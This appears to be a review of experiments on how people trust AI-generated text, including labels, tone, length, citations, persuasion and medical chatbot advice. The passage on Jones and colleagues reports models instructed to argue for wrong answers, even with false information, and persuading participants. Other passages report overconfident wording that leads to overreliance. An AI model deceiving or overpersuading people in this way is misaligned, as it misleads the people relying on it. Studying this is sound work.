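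### Distrusting the label and believing the text

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the effect of labeling headlines as AI-generated in two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. The label lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it, so it did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral likewise found that people trusted AI search results less on average than conventional ones. In a study of health posts that The Debrief describes, an AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible.

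An AI label can have only a small effect on how people rate content. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on support for it. The label lowered accuracy ratings less among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news.

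Readers' own suspicions may matter more than an official label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. Believing an image was AI-made lowered the news outlet's perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was real.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested most directly whether people still believe a text when they know an AI wrote it. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was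 told nothing about the author. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label.

The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.0 point smaller under the AI label than under the human one, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. The rises with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.1 points. Judgements of the message's accuracy did not differ significantly either. Wang and colleagues found a difference in accuracy ratings, perhaps because their sample was larger or because their label didn't describe the AI as an expert.

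In this experiment, the content and style of the messages mattered far more than who readers thought had written them. But the messages combined evidence, appeals to experts and fluent prose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of good arguments from those of good presentation. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected any factual errors before showing the messages to participants, so the result doesn't show whether readers would have believed a polished message that was wrong.

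## Experiments that vary presentation while accuracy stays fixed

Researchers can separate the effects of good presentation from those of good arguments by keeping an answer the same and changing one feature of its presentation, such as length or tone. Any difference in trust beyond chance then comes from that feature, because the answer's accuracy hasn't changed.

Most of these experiments used models released between 2022 and 2024. Readers probably respond to longer text in much the same way whichever model wrote it. The gap between how often readers believe a model is right and how often it is right is more likely to depend on the model, since newer models make fewer mistakes and may express doubt differently.

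### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's explanations and estimate the probability that its answers were right. Some participants rated answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice exam questions. Others rated answers that a small version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

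They also extracted each model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants never saw this number. The table shows how well it and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when the models gave their usual explanations. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Discrimination, model's confidence | Discrimination, participants | Discrimination gap |
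|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Participants beat chance, but by only a third to two-fifths as much as the models did. They were also much worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5's answers. On the exam questions, most of the error came from overestimating the models.

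The researchers gave 179 of the participants explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short one, and 9 for a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. Participants' confidence rose with each increase in length, but they didn't get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data favoured no real difference.

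A long explanation might reasonably make an expert somewhat more confident in an answer, because it gives them more chances to spot a mistake and they find none. These participants mostly couldn't check answers this way. Even those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not clearly better at judging the models' answers in it. The result therefore applies best to people reading outside their expertise, and specialists might get more from longer explanations.

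### Confident wording

The explanations in this experiment also varied in tone. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The phrase strongly affected participants' confidence in the answers of all three models.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose tone matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Compared with ratings of the models' usual explanations, the calibration gap narrowed for all three models. So did the discrimination gap, though the evidence for PaLM 2 was only moderate. Readers followed tone in both cases, and doing so helped them when tone reflected the model's confidence.

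Participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, though. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model with useful internal confidence would write explanations that hide it. One is training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. The other is that a model which has already committed to an answer then writes whatever text best fits that answer. Their experiments don't test either guess.

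Equally confident answers can deserve very different amounts of reliance, depending on the language and the model. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They had little besides this wording to go on when they said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

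In a separate test, the researchers had models answer 7,494 exam questions in each language and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in every answer. The table compares how much people relied on the most certain wording with the share of answers using that wording that were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly certain wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
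| GPT-4o's strongly certain answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly certain answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues call this overreliance in every language. That seems too strong for GPT-4o, whose most certain answers were right about 85% of the time. Relying on two-thirds of them isn't obviously too much. For the small Llama model in German, relying on 62% of such answers would mean accepting mostly wrong ones. A reader can't tell from "I am 100% sure" which model produced it, and Llama was about as accurate when it sounded unsure, so the phrase was almost useless for judging its answers. These comparisons are rough, since people and models faced different questions.

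GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, in line with how speakers of the two languages write. But bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English, so the additional hedges may not have made them more careful. People also tend to rely on a plain statement, such as "The answer is...", even more than on an emphatic claim of certainty, so a chatbot can lead people to rely on it just by leaving out its doubts.

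Tone may also affect how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a situation, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers started with sound reasoning, then removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail in some versions. They also swapped individual words to make the tone hesitant, neutral or confident.

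A confident tone cut the odds that a participant would report an error in the reasoning by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, which would lower a 50% chance of reporting one to 38%. This estimate pools sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to report errors rather than a failure to notice them. Tone had almost no effect on whether participants agreed with the verdict or how much they said they trusted the system.

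The quality of the reasoning, by contrast, did affect trust:

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Stated trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contradicted itself or described something that wasn't in the picture, but a confident tone had no effect on it. This is evidence against the idea that trust follows appearance. However, readers could find these faults by comparing one sentence with another, or the text with the picture. Most people rating GPT-3.5's answers to exam questions couldn't check them this way. Missing steps are harder to see, and about 60% of participants didn't report them.

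### Citations and other additions

A citation makes an answer look better supported, but it also gives the reader a way to check it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested both effects with 4,927 Americans in the spring of 2024. Participants read Google's AI search answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but the additions to it varied by group. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The measure of trust is the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

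| Change | Compared with | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| References | Plain AI answer | +0.09 |
| One invalid reference | All references valid | −0.02 |
| Statements coloured by how well web sources support them | Plain AI answer | −0.16 |
| Only doubtful statements coloured | Doubtful and supported statements coloured | −0.34 |
| Few users said to find the AI's information helpful | Many users said to | −0.21 |
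| Explanation of how AI search works | Plain AI answer | −0.01 |
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | Plain AI answer | +0.04 |

References raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. An invalid reference made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test. Li and Aral replaced a single link in each answer, usually with a dead one, and left any others intact, so participants had to click on that link to find out. The experiment shows that one bad link among several tends to go unnoticed, but not how people would react to citations that were plainly wrong.

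One of the nine answers comes closer to such a case. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included some measures for fighting deflation and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which references clearly raised trust, so here they raised trust in a partly wrong answer, even though the cited title showed that the article was about deflation.

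Li and Aral conclude that showing the AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low, but their figures only support this for low confidence. Participants in this group saw some answers with supported statements in green and doubtful ones in orange, and other answers with only the orange. If they saw the two versions about equally often, the average fall of 0.16 and the difference of 0.34 between the versions imply that the two-colour version left trust roughly unchanged and that nearly all of the fall came from the orange-only version. Nobody saw green alone, so the effect of showing only high confidence is unknown. The researchers had put orange on statements for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so trusting those answers less was sensible.

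The helpfulness figures are a purer test of appearance because they were random numbers. Participants read that some percentage of users had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. Switching that percentage from a high range to a low one changed trust more than twice as much as adding references did.

The experiment's evidence that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is weak. Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times, and 27% of the reshuffles produced a difference in trust as large as the one they had found. The experiment gave stronger evidence that people were less willing to share the same text with a friend when they believed an AI had written it.

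*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) found a larger effect of citations in a study where 303 people asked their own questions. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, which a Google search had matched to the answer, while others got random links taken from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and random ones by about 0.13. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

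Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower for trust on average. This is more likely because the people who happened to get them were less trusting to begin with than because they noticed that the citations were irrelevant. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and its address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it, which participants did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If only these readers could notice a random link, their trust would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But the answers with random citations that people checked scored 7.55 on average, and adding back 2.7 points would put them above the top of the scale. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more certain than they are. The same problem affects the main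 result, although Li and Aral's experiment, which had a much larger sample, points in the same direction.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked than to answers they didn't. Checking may have lowered their trust, or doubt may have led them to check. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, but participants chose when to check, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Checking a random citation had no detectable effect on people's trust in later answers.

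### When accuracy varies too

None of these experiments let people learn how often a tool was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In three of the experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. During the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched.

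The table shows how often the model persuaded participants in that last conversation. In the third experiment, the model always argued for a wrong answer to a participant who had felt very sure of the right one.

| Experiment | Participants learned the right answer each time | Model always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
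| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The model's record made a large difference when participants learned the right answer after each conversation, but no detectable difference when they didn't. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who got feedback. The first two experiments ran at different times, so other differences between their participants could have affected the comparison.

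The third experiment also varied presentation by giving another 217 participants only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, with no conversation. These messages persuaded people of the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations, a difference of 25 percentage points. That difference isn't purely one of surface quality, because a conversation adds reasons as well as fluent prose. For comparison, among people who got feedback on their conversations, a perfect record instead of a uniformly bad one raised acceptance of wrong answers by 46 points.

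Participants without feedback did respond to the content of the model's arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. One-line hints were no more persuasive when right (25%) than when wrong (32%). The model's arguments therefore seem to have helped people recognise right answers, but also to have led them to accept wrong ones. People who had resisted several bad arguments were no more wary of the model by the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-right model as wrong less often than the always-wrong one, yet they followed both about equally in the final conversation.

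The fourth experiment, with 386 people recruited online, used GPT-5 (August 2025), the newest model whose answers participants saw in any of these experiments. With feedback, a good record again made the AI more persuasive. GPT-5 won people over in the last conversation 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. When the adviser was another person, the record hardly mattered (51% and 45%). The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

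Across all the conversations, GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers, at 83% compared with 65%. It had a large lead from the first conversation, before anyone had seen a record. Its messages were about four times as long, but they may also have been better informed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models mostly starts high and falls when people see errors, instead of building up as the models perform well.

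These persuasion rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The researchers instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible, even when that meant giving false information, and chose questions on which people did no better than guessing. Participants weren't supposed to look anything up. They also got immediate, unambiguous feedback, which helped them more than any other part of the design and may be just as unusual in everyday use. For example, someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a job application and is rejected can't easily tell whether the advice was to blame.

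## Experiments on medical advice from chatbots

Patients rarely get clear feedback on medical advice, because many complaints go away whatever they do and a missed illness may not become apparent for months. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing patient cases, having doctors agree on the right answers in advance, and comparing participants' beliefs and choices with those answers.

### Judging written advice

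*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four doctors rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and 44% as low in accuracy.

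They ran three experiments with 100 participants each. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and did about as well as chance. In the second, 96 people who passed a screening check rated ten answers each without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
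| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |

Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers. The inaccurate AI answers also scored higher on trust than the doctors', but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences in willingness to follow the advice. Accuracy made little difference to trust in the AI answers, with a gap of 0.20 points between accurate and inaccurate ones, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

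The "inaccurate" answers may not have been very inaccurate, though. Each of the four doctors gave an answer three points for "yes, accurate", two for "maybe" and one for "no", and a total of nine or less put it in the low group, so an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low. These doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, and three of them marked the AI's answers down. When six other doctors rated the same material without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and those of the HealthTap doctors. Some answers in the low group may therefore have been no worse than the human ones.

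The human replies were also a weak benchmark because some were carelessly written. Some contained spelling mistakes and missing words, and one repeated most of the question before telling the writer to see a doctor. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length or reading ease between the three kinds of answer, but those measures don't detect hurried writing. Participants may have just preferred the tidier text. That would be an effect of surface quality, but weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a doctor who has taken time over a reply.

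In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found a far larger effect of accuracy. They showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about five complaints, ranging from heartburn to chest pain. Ten of the replies were right and five were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong replies about two points less on a seven-point scale. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that each right reply was accurate, compared with 11% to 36% for the wrong ones. Age, health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice were not significantly associated with trust.

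Denecke and Gabarron also report that tone had little influence, but their study barely tested it, because the tentative wording evidently didn't sound tentative to participants. On average across the published figures, they rated the confidence of replies meant to sound confident at 4.9 out of 7, and that of tentative ones at 5.0. Their ratings varied with accuracy instead, averaging 5.4 for right replies and 4.0 for wrong ones. Perhaps people who think a reply is wrong also hear it as less confident. If so, belief in a reply can affect how confident it sounds, as well as the reverse.

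The results for disclaimers are just as hard to interpret. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to nearly 90% across replies without one. The reply that drew 89% said heartburn is never dangerous, so its content may have worried people more than its disclaimer did. The researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the replies in the same order. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and the researchers decided which were accurate without having a clinician check.

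The size of the accuracy effect probably depends on the kind of error. Only 11% of participants accepted the claim about heartburn, which most adults can reject from general knowledge. But 36% accepted a more plausible, and therefore more dangerous, reply that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration.

### Plausibility and the source label

If people spot wrong advice because it clashes with their beliefs, they should also be wary of correct advice that clashes with them. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which a fictional patient got advice on lowering cholesterol and on chest discomfort. Half read the advice most people would expect, such as cutting saturated fat or going straight to an emergency department. The other half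 read advice that the researchers considered accurate but surprising. It endorsed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, and suggested treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of three sources: a licensed nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The table shows average ratings across both conversations.

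| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Patient should take it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The source and the plausibility of the advice affected its credibility about equally. Plausibility mattered more than the source for whether the patient should take the advice. Plausibility also had a larger effect on credibility when the stakes were higher, with a gap of 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for diet. People penalised surprising advice about as much when it came from a nurse as when it came from a machine.

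Readers judge plausibility by comparing the content with something they know, so it isn't a surface feature in the sense used here. This comparison works well for catching absurd errors, but it fails on the questions where people most need advice, because they wouldn't have guessed the right answer.

People found advice from the "AI nurse" no more credible than advice from ChatGPT, despite the specialist label. Those who doubted doctors in general tended to think the "AI nurse" more competent, but the correlation was small (r = 0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis. The label's effect may be smaller in everyday use, because Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not correctly say where the advice had come from. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled answers as a doctor's, an AI's or an AI-assisted doctor's. The labels made little difference overall,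 but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Participants in these studies judged advice that somebody else had asked for. A person with symptoms has to decide what to tell the chatbot, understand the reply and act on it, and can make a mistake at each step.

People usually fear that someone will follow bad advice. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, mention a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on eating less salt. This was a clear case of overreliance, but a single case can't show how common such harm is, or whether the user believed the advice because of how it was written.

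The largest experiment on self-diagnosis found a different pattern. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the best next step for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

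Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five next steps and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. The table shows the results for the same task in the conversations and in the users' answers.

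| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who used them did worse than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that just under half of the control group named one.

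Some of the loss happened before the model gave any diagnosis. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16 of them. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One gave a user part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

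Two users described the headache scenario, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed, but Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first user how the headache began, whereas GPT-4o didn't make up for the missing detail.

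The larger drop came after the model had named a relevant condition. GPT-4o, for example, named one in 65.7% of conversations, but users included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. In at least 31% of conversations with GPT-4o, and at least 39% with Command R+, the model named a relevant condition and the user left it out.

The models usually suggested several possible conditions, which made the choice harder. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. This was only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Like the readers of exam answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, they had very little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

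Overreliance explains only part of these results. Users who dropped a correct suggestion were relying on the chatbot too little. Users who left out symptoms got a worse answer than the model could have given, regardless of how much they then relied on it. A warning not to trust the chatbot would help with neither problem, and might make the first one worse.

Appearance mattered to some people. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". After the task, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had named fewer relevant conditions and were no better at choosing the next step. They were about as confident in their choices as the control group. Nobody had told them how well they had done, so their willingness to recommend chatbots may have depended more on having had a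 pleasant conversation than on its result.

The differences were smaller for deciding what a patient should do next, which probably matters more than naming the condition. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time on average, while people in all four groups, including the control group, did so about 43% of the time. The gap between model and user was not statistically significant for Llama 3. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

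The scoring may have favoured the control group when participants had to name conditions. Health websites organise their pages by condition, so someone who has just read a page can write down its name, while a chatbot user may have absorbed the advice without remembering the names. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they didn't have. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

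Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well it worked with real people and wouldn't have learned which cases went wrong.

In an experiment by Kopka and colleagues, 385 British participants each read one of 27 scenarios and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and waiting. They then read advice generated by OpenAI's o3 and chose again. Kopka and colleagues report that participants' trust in the specific advice predicted switching to the AI's recommendation better than general questionnaires about trust in technology did.

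### Tests of the tool alone

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues began within weeks of the launch. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 medical specialties, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then gave the tool 16 versions of each scenario and collected 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race, whether someone else played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

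*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 51.6% of the emergencies and too urgent for 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. ChatGPT Health may have leaned towards the middle, since a tool that told everybody to see a doctor in the next few days would make both kinds of error. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but did worse where the danger was less obvious. The percentages depend heavily on the mix of cases, because the 960 responses cover only 60 medical problems.

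Some of the dangerous answers contained the information needed to see that they were wrong. In one asthma scenario, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. An attentive reader might notice the contradiction, as most participants did when Park and colleagues planted contradictions in a model's reasoning, but a frightened patient might read only the recommendation. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the tool without users, so their results measure its reliability, not how much people would have relied on it.

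Hua and colleagues object to the format of such tests. Each scenario gives the tool a complete case and asks for an urgency category, whereas real patients reveal their symptoms gradually, and sometimes the right response is a question. The test results could therefore understate or overstate how well a chatbot would do with real patients. A chatbot that asked good questions might do better in conversation than on a fixed description, but Bean and colleagues found that people conversing with the models did much worse than the models did alone.

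*CARE-BENCH* tries to measure this by releasing the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 such stages. Their main score, macro-F1, is out of 100. It averages performance over the four responses and counts both missed cases and false alarms. The models scored between 31 and 50 when given only the patient's words, and between 47 and 63 when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action.

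When the right response was a question, only 33.5% of the instructed models' replies asked one without also recommending care prematurely. This is relevant to the first loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment, because many users don't know which symptoms matter and the models often don't ask. ChatGPT-5.5's reply to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" shows that a thorough answer can still be poor. It told the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and put its questions at the end. Every part was medically relevant, but a dizzy person would have struggled to find the next step.

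The scores are less precise than they look. GPT-5.5 helped build the cases and also classified each answer as one of the four responses. A public health student and a medical trainee did the human checking while the cases were being built. Long answers with several messages are hard to assign to a single category.

### Real patients before a doctor's visit

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when patients take a chatbot's advice seriously. The researchers randomly offered patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointments. The study covered more than 10,000 visits, and 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it.

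The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. In line with this advice, offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Because few people took up the offer, the implied effects on those who used the chatbot are about six times as large.

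These patients passed the general message of the advice on to their doctors, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants often came away without the specific diagnosis. A message such as "be careful with antibiotics" may be easier to take from a conversation than the name of a disease. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views. In surveys, patients offered the chatbot reported lower satisfaction with the visit and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, though several of these estimates are imprecise.

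Chen and colleagues can't say whether patients were better off. Overprescribing is well documented in China, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but patients may have needed some of the missing ones. The researchers argue that the chatbot's caution may reflect its developer's fear of lawsuits more than medical evidence, and patients had no easy way to tell which was behind it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

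Doctors can check a diagnosis against their own knowledge, so they should be harder to mislead. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested this in *Do as AI say* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants were told that an AI had produced them.

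The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't affect their diagnoses. They were about 40% more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors were about 38% more accurate.

The radiologists did better than the other doctors when the advice was wrong. Only 28% of them got both diagnoses wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors, and 28% got both right, compared with 17%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both wrong "susceptible", but some of them would presumably have got those X-rays wrong without any advice. No participants worked without advice, so the study can't separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by right ones.

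Experience made more difference in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
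|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, with no fluent prose or confident explanation, so automation bias can occur without polished text. The radiologists did have one good reason to follow the system, since its suggestions for the first ten images were all correct.

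*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one of the two groups. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the suggestions, and those who got the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

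The newsletter AI-Rx reports a drop of 14 percentage points from the control group's 84.9% and attributes it to "AI exposure". That is misleading, because the control group also had AI advice. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and showed that training and free choice didn't prevent harm from errors. It doesn't show that doctors would have done better without AI, or how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

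Explaining AI recommendations hasn't been a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Citations and expert readers

Doctors are more likely to catch an error in a recommendation when they can also read its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors who worked in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with passages from a textbook and clinical guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and decided whether to change their own.

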